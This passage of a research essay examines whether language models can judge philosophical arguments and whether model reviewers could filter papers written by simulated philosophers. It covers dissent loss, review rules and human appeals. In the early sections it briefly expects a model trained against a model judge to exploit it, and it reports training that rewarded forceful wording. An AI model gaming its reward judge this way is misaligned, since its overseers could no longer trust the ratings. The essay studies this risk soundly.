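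The way the researchers chose model-written critiques may have had the opposite effect, making the dataset harder for models than a random sample would be. They picked many critiques on which their best model judges disagreed, and some that those judges had wrongly rated highly. The post that released part of the data, *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available (AI for AI safety/AI for philosophy)*, called it "half-baked" but of very high quality compared with typical AI datasets.

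*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* looked more closely at critiques that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower. The untrained Qwen model rated the model-written ones 0.72 on average and the human-written ones 0.62. It gave 0.9 or more to 29% of the model-written critiques and 10% of the human-written ones. Author agents would produce only model-written arguments, so overrating bad ones matters more for a filter than the average error does. Qwen may favour the way models write, but the gap could also exist because the researchers chose critiques that had fooled other judges.

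After training on a few hundred expert ratings, the model rated none of these weak critiques 0.9 or higher. Across all the test critiques, training closed about half of the gap in ranking error between Qwen and Opus 4.8. The improvement remained when the researchers reworded the critiques, and rewording had hardly changed even the untrained model's ratings. Exact phrasing can't explain the result, but a cue that survives rewording, such as the type of objection, still could. The researchers expect that a model rewarded for high ratings from such a judge would find many ways to exploit it.

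### Judging everyday arguments

Other studies test models on arguments about ordinary public controversies, usually comparing their judgments with crowdworkers'. In *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin, 2026), 12 open-weight models compared pairs of arguments from a collection of 1,271. They judged each pair on logic, persuasiveness and how much the arguments helped to resolve the disagreement. The best model, Llama-70B, agreed with the crowdworkers at a Cohen's kappa of 0.49, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Rankings built from its choices correlated with the human rankings at 0.33 to 0.48.

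The models changed their answer on a repeated run in fewer than 8% of cases, so random variation explains little of the disagreement. It is unknown how much comes from the human judgments, because only one crowdworker judged each pair and we can't tell how often a second would have agreed. The models are also older than those that scored highest on the philosophy test.

*ArgBench* (2026), a collection of argumentation tasks, likewise found substantial room for improvement in judging argument quality. When asked to reason step by step, Qwen3-32B reached its token limit without answering in 76% of the quality tasks. A filter would need a rule for such cases, since a missing verdict isn't evidence against a paper.

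Agreement between models can look much better. In *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026), two model judges assessed how models defended their answers to moral dilemmas and agreed on 89.6% of 3,389 items. But most of the models being judged hardly ever failed a criterion, so two judges that passed nearly everything would also have agreed most of the time. People resolved the 352 disagreements, but these wouldn't have included errors that both judges made.

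### Rewarding a model for arguing well

If a model can recognise good arguments, training it to produce them might also improve its moral judgment. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet tested this idea at Google DeepMind with a small Gemma model that judged its own work (*Consistency Is Not Validity*, 2026).

Researchers took 156 dilemmas from classic works of literature and used a logic program to confirm that each involved two duties that nobody could fulfil together. The model argued each dilemma from five ethical perspectives, such as utilitarianism and Kantian ethics, and wrote eight answers for each. It then compared every pair of answers in both orders. If its preference changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie. Training rewarded the answers it preferred.

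The researchers first tested the judge, a small model, on 15,000 pairs of arguments rated by crowdworkers. They left out pairs on which its choices were inconsistent. Where people clearly preferred one argument, the small model chose the same one 93% of the time, and a larger Gemma model did so 95% of the time. Where people were nearly evenly split, the figures were 55% and 57%, close to chance. Some of that drop is unavoidable because human preferences in close cases are partly noise.

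On a separate set of arguments, the larger model's agreement with three experts (a rank correlation of 0.45 to 0.47) was about as strong as the experts' agreement with one another (0.43 to 0.55), which was only moderate.

Training made the small model's answers more forceful. They contained more words such as "must" and "should" and fewer concessions, and the judge had directly rewarded the words of obligation. The researchers then gave the model tests it hadn't seen in training:

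| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changed when the options swapped places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Sided with whoever told the story, from both perspectives | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepted the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Chose the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became more consistent, but its moral judgment didn't improve. It was about as likely as before to agree with both sides of a conflict when each told its own version, and it was slightly worse at identifying the moral of a fable, the only test with an agreed correct answer. The experiment used one small model, and a better judge might reward better qualities. The judge preferred forceful language, much as model reviewers give cautious papers lower scores.

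### What philosophers report

On Daily Nous, a news site for the profession, philosophers have described their experiences with AI feedback. These are anecdotes, many from people using pseudonyms, and they can't show how often such feedback is good or bad.

Daily Nous' *Illicit Use of AI by Philosophers Refereeing for Journals*, from spring 2026, begins with a doctoral student whose paper had received two reports. One was detailed and fairly positive and suggested substantial revisions, while the other recommended rejection. The student later came to believe that an AI had written the positive one, partly because detection tools flagged it, though commenters warned that such tools are unreliable. Another commenter suspected that a fellow referee's report was AI-written. That report combined general praise with detailed suggestions that would be easy to carry out.

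One commenter tested Claude Opus 4.6 on a rough draft of about 5,000 words that they knew didn't discuss a major body of literature. The model's review missed this omission, raised a few trivial concerns, one of them based on a misunderstanding, and called the paper publishable after minor revisions. It also missed an inference that depended on a questionable assumption, a problem the author learned about only after sending the draft to another philosopher. Both failures are omissions, like the errors that every system missed in Litvak's test.

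Another commenter replied that asking a model to "evaluate this draft" is too open-ended, and that models do better on narrow tasks, such as extracting the premises of a section and checking whether the conclusion follows. Daniel Weltman asked for examples of subtle problems a model had caught this way. Kenny Easwaran, who had also had poor results with his own papers, thought better instructions might help.

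Scott Forschler reported a more favourable experience. He said that ChatGPT had sometimes given him better feedback than human reviewers had, for example on which authors to read, and that human reviewers had rejected his papers over claims he never made. He suggested using models to supplement human referees, with a person always checking the result.

In a later discussion on Daily Nous, *If You Think You're Refereeing an AI-Written Submission, What Should You Do?*, Easwaran described about a dozen submissions he had suspected, as an editor, of being largely AI-written. Only one had seemed promising enough to send to a referee. Some of the others carefully set up a formalism and never used it, or promised an argument and never gave it.

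## Could model reviewers filter the work of simulated philosophers?

Language models can already imitate individual philosophers. *Publishing Robots*, by Eva, Hadsell and Huitt, cites an experiment in which Schwitzgebel and colleagues trained a model on the work of Daniel Dennett. Experts on Dennett had difficulty telling the model's words from his. But the real Dennett spent decades answering critics, and a lone imitation has nobody to point out its mistakes. To supply such criticism, a designer could have models imitate many philosophers, exchange papers and review one another's work, with a filter deciding which papers enter the record.

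Writers on AI and philosophy support parts of this idea. An interview published by the University of Maryland discusses "Synthetic Socrates", the idea that people might one day offload philosophical research onto AI. Eva and colleagues want journals to publish excellent papers by AI systems, but don't want AI reviewers to be the only judges, because the resulting philosophy could drift away from anything people care about. Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, argues that AI systems will face philosophical questions people can't answer for them, and will have to reason about them in ways people would endorse on reflection. He recommends starting with good human examples and the best human judges, and doesn't propose a community of model reviewers.

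None of these writers defends the complete design, which depends on several claims. Reviewers must be able to find faults in an argument without knowing whether its conclusion is true. The simulated philosophers must disagree enough to criticise one another, and the reviewers must notice faults that the authors missed. The filter must also keep unpopular positions in the record long enough for someone to develop them.

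### Faults that don't depend on the conclusion

The first claim is the easiest to defend. Suppose a simulated philosopher submits this argument against free will:

1. Necessarily, if it is true today that Ann will walk to work tomorrow, then she will walk to work tomorrow.
2. It is true today that Ann will walk to work tomorrow.
3. Therefore, Ann will necessarily walk to work tomorrow.

The conclusion doesn't follow. The first premise only rules out the case where the prediction is true and Ann stays at home. Likewise, a widow must have been married, but that doesn't mean she was bound to marry. A reviewer can reject the argument for this reason without deciding whether people have free will.

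The author agent can easily repair the argument, however, by adding that nobody can change what is already true, so the second premise is itself necessary. The new argument is valid, and the reviewer has to judge whether a truth about tomorrow is fixed in the way a past event is, which philosophers have debated since Aristotle. Almost any argument becomes valid if the author adds enough premises. The review still helps by making the disputed assumption explicit, but a validity check can't determine whether the filter should accept it.

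Eva and colleagues expect AI to become very good at noticing when authors talk past one another, ignore important possibilities or overlook relevant work in other fields. A reviewer can point out these faults without taking sides. However, the results on rated arguments show that current models still misjudge some simple objections.

Removing such faults is worthwhile only if philosophy gains something from it. In Leiter Reports' *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers*, Dan Kaufman argues that philosophy will never produce a "pile of truths", because every major question has remained in dispute for millennia and supposedly refuted theories keep returning. One reader, A.B. Jimenez-Cordero, replies that philosophers do accumulate knowledge of which arguments fail and why. For example, behaviourism, which identifies mental states with dispositions to behave, has trouble with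 Hilary Putnam's imagined "super-spartans", who feel pain but never show it. A record could preserve this kind of knowledge even if nobody ever settles what the mind is.

Kaufman also thinks that philosophy expresses a particular person's outlook and depends on conversation with colleagues. If he is right, a simulated community would miss the purpose of philosophy however well its filter worked. Jimenez-Cordero concedes that this is the more interesting challenge.

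Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, give a rough idea of how much a reviewer can check. They took ten criteria from 13 sets of review guidelines, mostly in computer science, and rated the evidence available for each when a reviewer has to decide. They rated it relatively reliable for only one criterion, completeness of reporting. They rated it limited for five, including technical correctness and coverage of the literature, and unavailable for four, including novelty and significance.

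Model reviewers may judge correctness slightly better in philosophy than in experimental fields, because most of the evidence for a philosophical argument is in the paper itself, whereas a reviewer of an experiment has to trust that it happened. This is an inference from the classification, which doesn't cover philosophy. Novelty and significance would be as hard to judge as in other fields.

### No experiment to overrule the reviewer

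If a model reviewer wrongly rejects a paper about a drug, a later trial may show that the drug works. Carlsmith points out that this kind of feedback is never available in philosophy, and especially in ethics. In other fields where claims are hard to test, such as long-range forecasting, researchers can practise by making short-range forecasts and grading them. An ethicist can learn what other people came to believe, but their agreement doesn't show that they were right.

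Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same fact. Nobody needs a laboratory to work on Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about how to choose when someone has already predicted the choice, so AI systems could make progress on it faster than on questions that need physical experiments. The article notes that people know many things they can't directly verify, for example, that no leprechaun appeared in the bedroom two minutes ago and that stars still exist after they recede from view.

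These examples show that knowledge doesn't always require a direct test. They are weaker evidence that a reviewer's mistakes would be discovered, since almost nobody disputes the examples. The speed of philosophical work could also make this problem worse, because a community that runs a thousand rounds without correction can compound a reviewer's prejudice in each one.

Another reader of Leiter Reports argues that philosophy only seems to make no progress because the questions it succeeds with move to other fields. Philosophers once debated whether matter is made of atoms and whether the complexity of living things implies a designer, and these questions now belong to specialised sciences. This is a good reply to Kaufman, but it gives little reason to expect similar progress from a community that only exchanges papers. Observation and experiment did much to answer those questions, and simulated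 philosophers would have neither. Formal philosophy is the clearest exception, since a program can check a proof.

### Do simulated philosophers disagree enough?

Models can reproduce the average view of a profession fairly well. *Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025) compared simulated physicists and philosophers of science with real ones on 30 statements about science. Average agreement differed between the simulated and real groups by 8.4 percentage points for physicists and 8.9 for philosophers. But the human answers were more spread out.

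Shi and Haupt (2026), in *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, found the same narrowing when models simulated individual philosophers. They collected the profiles of 277 professional philosophers, including their specialisms, interests and doctoral training, and had seven models answer 100 survey questions as each philosopher would. The answers ran from 0 (reject) to 1 (accept). The variance per question averaged 0.062 for the real philosophers and between 0.026 and 0.043 for the models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave every philosopher the same answer on ten questions.

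The models also exaggerated how strongly a philosopher's specialism predicts their views. In a large survey of philosophers, specialists in ancient philosophy were 26 percentage points more likely than others to favour an Aristotelian account of practical reason. In the models' answers, the average difference was 69 points.

Part of this narrowing may come from the setting Shi and Haupt used, which makes a model give its most likely answer every time. Suppose 60% of specialists and 34% of other philosophers hold a view. A model that gives its best guess for each person will say that all the specialists hold it and none of the others do. These guesses are as accurate as the profile allows, but they turn a 26-point difference into a 100-point one and remove all disagreement within each group. Drawing answers at random in the right proportions would restore some of the spread, and Shi and Haupt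 suggest testing this.

Randomness wouldn't make the simulated philosophers' positions combine in the way real philosophers' positions do. The correlation between the models' pattern of combinations and the human pattern was at most about 0.16, though the human pattern is uncertain because each question had only about 53 human answers on average. Training one model on older survey data brought the overall strength of the correlations between its answers closer to the human level, but the trained model gave identical answers for all philosophers on 15 questions.

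These studies concern survey answers, and a simulated philosopher with access to a real one's books might do better. But the evidence on longer texts isn't encouraging. *Argument Collapse* (2026) compared essays on contested public questions by people and by models from different companies. The models kept returning to the same few arguments. Even when the researchers fixed the main argument, the models' supporting arguments converged, and were more general and hedged than the concrete, topic-specific points that people made. AI Impacts' *The purpose of philosophical AI will be* describes simulated debates between language-model agents as extremely stereotypical, with mostly stale commonplaces and no new patterns of argument, though this is one person's experience with models that are now old.

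*Philosophical Cyborg (Part 1)* reported in 2023 that models were supportive and hard to prompt into useful criticism of a user's approach. GPT-5's reviews of conference papers contain dozens of points, so a shortage of criticism is no longer the main problem. It is still unclear whether the reviewers would raise objections that the authors hadn't already considered. If one model plays all the philosophers, each persona is limited to that model's knowledge. Different models make correlated errors in other tasks, which suggests that using several would only partly help. None of these studies measured shared blind spots in reviews of philosophical papers, so the third claim remains untested.

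### How a small gap can remove dissent

Even a modest preference for familiar views can have a large effect over many rounds. Suppose 20% of the papers submitted in the first round dissent from the dominant view in the record. The reviewers accept 30% of the dissenting papers and 40% of the rest. Author agents then imitate the accepted papers, so the share of dissent in each round's submissions matches the share among those accepted in the previous round.

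Of 1,000 papers in the first round, 200 dissent and 60 of them get in, along with 320 of the other 800. Dissent is now 60 of 380 papers, or 15.8%. Each further round multiplies the ratio of dissenting to other papers by 0.3/0.4, so if *d* is the share of dissent in the papers accepted in round *n*,

*d* / (1 − *d*) = (0.2 / 0.8) × (0.3 / 0.4)ⁿ.

After ten rounds the ratio is 0.0141, so dissenting papers make up about 1.4% of those accepted. This happens even though no reviewer banned the minority view and the filter accepted nearly a third of the papers defending it in every round. The table shows how the result changes under other assumptions.

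| Assumption | Dissent among papers accepted in round ten |
|---|---|
| 30% of dissenting papers accepted, 40% of others | 1.4% |
| 38% of dissenting papers accepted, 40% of others | 13.0% |
| Equal acceptance rates | 20.0% |
| 30% and 40%, with a tenth of places reserved for dissent | 10.0% |
| 30% and 40%, with authors imitating the whole record | 8.0% |
| 30% and 40%, with a tenth of submissions from authors who ignore the record | 5.3% |

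The reserved share starts to matter in the third round, when dissent would otherwise fall below 10%. From then on, 100 of every 1,000 submissions dissent, and the filter has to accept 40 of them to fill a tenth of the places. The reviewers would have accepted 30. The reserve works by equalising the acceptance rates for dissenting and other papers, which means admitting ten papers per round that the reviewers would have rejected.

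The last two rows show changes to the authors instead of the reviewers. In the fifth row, each round adds the same number of papers, and authors imitate everything accepted so far, so early dissenting papers keep their influence. In the last row, a tenth of the submissions come from authors who dissent 20% of the time regardless of what the record contains, and dissent levels off at about 5% of accepted papers. Both changes are easy to make, and neither requires the filter to classify papers as dissenting.

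The acceptance rates in the example are hypothetical. SUTO's conferences showed a wider gap, but it was between papers close to their authors' recent work and papers far from it, not between orthodox and dissenting ones. Times Higher Education's *AI-assisted reviews will result in ordinary, uncontroversial research* predicts that AI review reports will keep requiring the same structure, theory and methods until whole disciplines stagnate. It is an opinion piece and doesn't measure the effect.

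A lower acceptance rate for dissenting papers doesn't prove that the reviewers are biased. If 30% of the dissenting papers and 40% of the others are good, a perfect filter would accept them at those rates, and the community would be right to abandon the minority view. In philosophy, no later experiment can show whether the gap came from quality or bias, which is a reason to abandon minority views slowly.

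*Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) uses Peterson's term "knowledge collapse" for a progressive narrowing of the information available to people. It adds that some narrowing is desirable, such as when training makes a model's answers more accurate. Similarly, a record of philosophical papers should contain fewer bad arguments over time.

### Criticism and diversity in human communities

Philosophers of science have argued for decades about these problems in human research. In *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990), Helen Longino argues that evidence supports a hypothesis only given background assumptions, which researchers may not notice they are making. A community can expose these assumptions if its members don't all share them. She therefore treats objectivity as a feature of communities and sets four conditions for it: recognised places for criticism, shared standards that critics can appeal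 to, a community that changes its beliefs in response to criticism, and equal intellectual authority among qualified members.

A simulated community with review satisfies the first condition, and its prompts can state the standards. The third is harder to meet, because an author agent can satisfy a reviewer by adding a sentence that acknowledges the objection without changing the argument. A filter in which one model decides what everyone else will read violates the fourth. People also dispute whether a model belongs among the qualified members. One reader of Daily Nous wrote "Chatbots are not my peers" about AI refereeing.

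If the simulated philosophers all run on the same model, they may share the hidden assumptions that criticism is supposed to expose. But a reviewer can argue from a view it doesn't hold. A model that leans towards utilitarianism can still state a Kantian's objection, and the author must answer it. This works for objections that philosophers have already written down, but an assumption that nobody questions in the training data would probably survive review.

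Kevin Zollman studies how long a community should go on disagreeing. In *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010), he models scientists who choose between two methods, see their own results and some of their colleagues', and use whichever method seems better. If everyone sees every result, a run of bad luck can make them all abandon the better method, and then nobody collects the evidence that would bring them back. His historical example is the hypothesis that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. Most researchers dropped it for decades after a 1954 study of more than 1,000 patients found no bacteria in the stomach, but bacteria turned out to cause most ulcers.

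In the model, a group does better if its members share fewer results or start with stronger opinions, because either change keeps both methods in use for longer. Making both changes at once keeps the disagreement going too long. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor replied in 2017 that limited sharing helps only on hard problems, where the methods are nearly equal and the evidence is scarce. On easier problems, sharing everything is faster and just as reliable.

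Philosophy seems hard enough to qualify, but Zollman's model doesn't apply directly. His scientists eventually benefit from diversity because each trial gives them evidence about which method is better. Simulated philosophers have only arguments, so more time helps them only if reviewers can recognise the better ones at least slightly more often than not. If reviewers can do this, a designer could divide the community into groups with separate records and merge them after several rounds. Otherwise, the groups may drift towards different views for no good reason.

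Remco Heesen and Liam Kofi Bright make the most direct challenge to filtering in *Is Peer Review a Good Idea?* (2021), where they argue that science should abolish review before publication. Authors would post papers when they thought them ready, and readers and journals would assess them afterwards. This would save authors and reviewers a lot of time and spread results sooner, and Heesen and Bright find no good evidence that the existing system sorts papers well enough to justify the time and delay. They also discuss the objections that outsiders would lose a sign that experts had checked a paper, and that famous authors might attract an even larger share of the attention.

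The argument from time is weaker for a simulated community, where a review takes little time. The objection about attention is stronger, because an author agent can't read thousands of papers and has to rely on a search tool. If the community admits everything, the tool's ranking becomes the filter, and it may favour familiar work too. Bright, Heesen and Marcus Arvan later argued that public review would sort papers better because more people would judge each one. Adding more model reviewers would help less, because their errors are correlated.

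### Rules for rejecting and admitting papers

One design lets reviewers reject a paper only for a fault they can demonstrate, such as an invalid step, a misquotation or a failure to address an objection already in the record. The reviewer must identify the passage, and a second model must confirm the fault. Reviewers can no longer reject a paper because they find its conclusion implausible, which addresses their preference for familiar views. However, the rule would still admit large numbers of valid arguments from worthless premises.

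The rule may also be harder on dissenting papers, even if the reviewer has no preference, because a paper that challenges the record has more published objections to answer. Suppose that for each objection a paper answers, the reviewer has an independent 3% chance of wrongly claiming it went unanswered. An orthodox paper that has to answer five objections would then have a 14% chance of facing at least one false charge, and a dissenting paper that has to answer 20 would have a 46% chance. A designer could reduce this difference by capping the number of objections any paper has to answer.

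A community could instead publish every paper with its reviews attached, much as Heesen and Bright suggest for human researchers. A wrongful rejection then couldn't remove a position from the record, and later authors could dispute the reviews as well as the papers. Author agents would still have to decide which papers to read, and Wang and colleagues cite evidence that early judgments can influence later ones. An agent that reads a hostile review first may never judge the argument fairly. The record would also contain all the invalid arguments, and an agent that overlooked the reviewers' warnings could build on those arguments.

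Admitting papers that reviewers disagree about protects contested work. A majority vote, the usual alternative, can filter it out. Suppose three reviewers judge each paper independently, and the 30% and 40% acceptance rates in the example apply to each reviewer.

| Rule | Dissenting papers accepted | Others accepted | Dissent after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 30.0% | 40.0% | 1.4% |
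| Two of three must accept | 21.6% | 35.2% | 0.2% |
| One of three must accept | 65.7% | 78.4% | 4.1% |

The majority vote widens the relative gap, so dissent vanishes faster than with a single reviewer. Accepting every paper that at least one reviewer likes slows the loss but lets in about three-quarters of all submissions. Every rule rejects a paper that all the reviewers dislike for the same bad reason.

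Some disagreement among reviewers is just noise. A researcher quoted by the Science Media Centre said that the AI reviewers at one conference often disagreed and varied in quality. A designer could run each reviewer several times and count only the disagreements that persist.

Disagreement may also depend on how much power each participant has. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) studied groups of agents generating ideas. In groups that gave some members more authority, using three different models instead of one raised diversity by 34% in one arrangement and 15% in another. Groups of equals were already diverse, and mixing models did not make them more so. The researchers think different models disrupt a polite consensus around the senior members. They tested only one assignment of models to roles and did not include a review filter, so it is only a guess that mixed models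 would help most where reviewers have the most power.

### Testing reviewers and limiting their power

Planting known errors in papers shows how often reviewers catch a demonstrable fault. A designer could take sound papers and insert the mistake about necessity from the free-will argument, misattribute a claim, or delete the reply to an obvious objection. Putting the same mistake into papers for and against free will would also show whether reviewers excuse it when they find the conclusion familiar. Detecting a difference as large as 30% versus 40% in how often they catch it would take about 360 papers on each side for an 80% chance of success. These tests can't measure how well reviewers judge a premise that philosophers dispute, because there is no agreed answer to check their judgments against.

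Wang and colleagues' proposal, from October 2026, takes it for granted that some bad judgments will remain and tries to limit the damage they do. It has four principles:

- The reviewer who writes a criticism should not alone decide how much it counts.
- Someone else should check an influential judgment before it affects the decision.
- Authors and others should be able to challenge a judgment and have it reversed.
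- If a poorly supported judgment influenced a decision, the record should show both the judgment and its correction.

The check covers whether the evidence supports the criticism, whether it interprets the paper correctly, and whether the problem is serious enough to justify its effect on the decision. Suppose a reviewer recommends rejecting the free-will paper because it doesn't cite Aristotle. The checker confirms that the citation is missing and that Aristotle discussed the question. But if the argument doesn't depend on his view, the omission doesn't justify rejection, and the criticism becomes advice to the author.

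Wang and colleagues describe a version that combines people and models on two tracks. On the first, a model writes a criticism without a score, and human supervisors record where they agree, where they disagree and what the criticism missed. On the second, people write reviews, and a model assigns the score that best fits each review and examines the review's support. Participants in one track do not see the other's intermediate work, and a human chair makes the decision.

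A trial of this procedure used a single borderline paper and its four original reviews, with four recruited supervisors, an experienced area chair and ChatGPT-5.1. All four supervisors found checking the model's criticism easier than ordinary reviewing, and the model identified some scores that didn't match the reasons given. The chair found the decision neither clearly easier nor harder. The trial shows that people can carry out the procedure, but it covered too few papers to show that decisions improve.

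For simulated philosophers, the proposal would keep one reviewer's taste from deciding whether a paper is accepted. The reversal rule lets a later argument reopen a rejection, which is especially useful where no experiment will expose a mistake. But if models fill every role, the checker may share the reviewer's blind spot and approve a bad criticism. Wang and colleagues accept that agreement between the two doesn't make a judgment correct, and that their design doesn't settle how to combine criticisms into a decision. Judging whether an objection is serious enough also requires the skill measured by the rated-arguments tests, on which models don't yet match the experts.

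### Appeals to people

Of these designs, only a human appeal brings in a judge that isn't a model. It could correct a prejudice that every model reviewer shares and keep the community working on questions that matter to people. It would also give human readers a reason to trust the result. Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026) argues that a journal's acceptance is valuable largely as evidence that several expert humans judged a paper worthy, and acceptance by models alone would not provide that evidence.

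Appeals cover only the papers that someone contests, so they don't catch bad papers that every reviewer accepted. People also have favourite positions, and there are too few people to hear thousands of appeals. Eva and colleagues discuss a similar shortage at human journals. They propose that at least one person check each AI paper and vouch for it as its sponsor, and they suggest limits such as one sponsored paper per philosopher per year or a minimum of three sponsors per paper. In a simulated community, people could sponsor appeals in the same way. Those who know a neglected position well could then rescue its best papers without reading everything else.

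A prize contest may soon provide human verdicts for testing model reviewers. The *AI philosophy competition* offers $11,000 for AI-written essays, with a deadline of 31 October 2026 and results due at the end of January. The judges include David Chalmers and Hilary Greaves, and entrants have to explain how they produced each essay. Researchers could have model reviewers rank the same essays and see which ones the philosophers valued but the models would have rejected. Leiter Reports' *AI Philosophy Competition* (2026) calls the judges good but notes that they lean towards technical areas, where models might be expected to do better. Agreement with this panel would therefore be weaker evidence about how models judge work in ethics or the history of philosophy.
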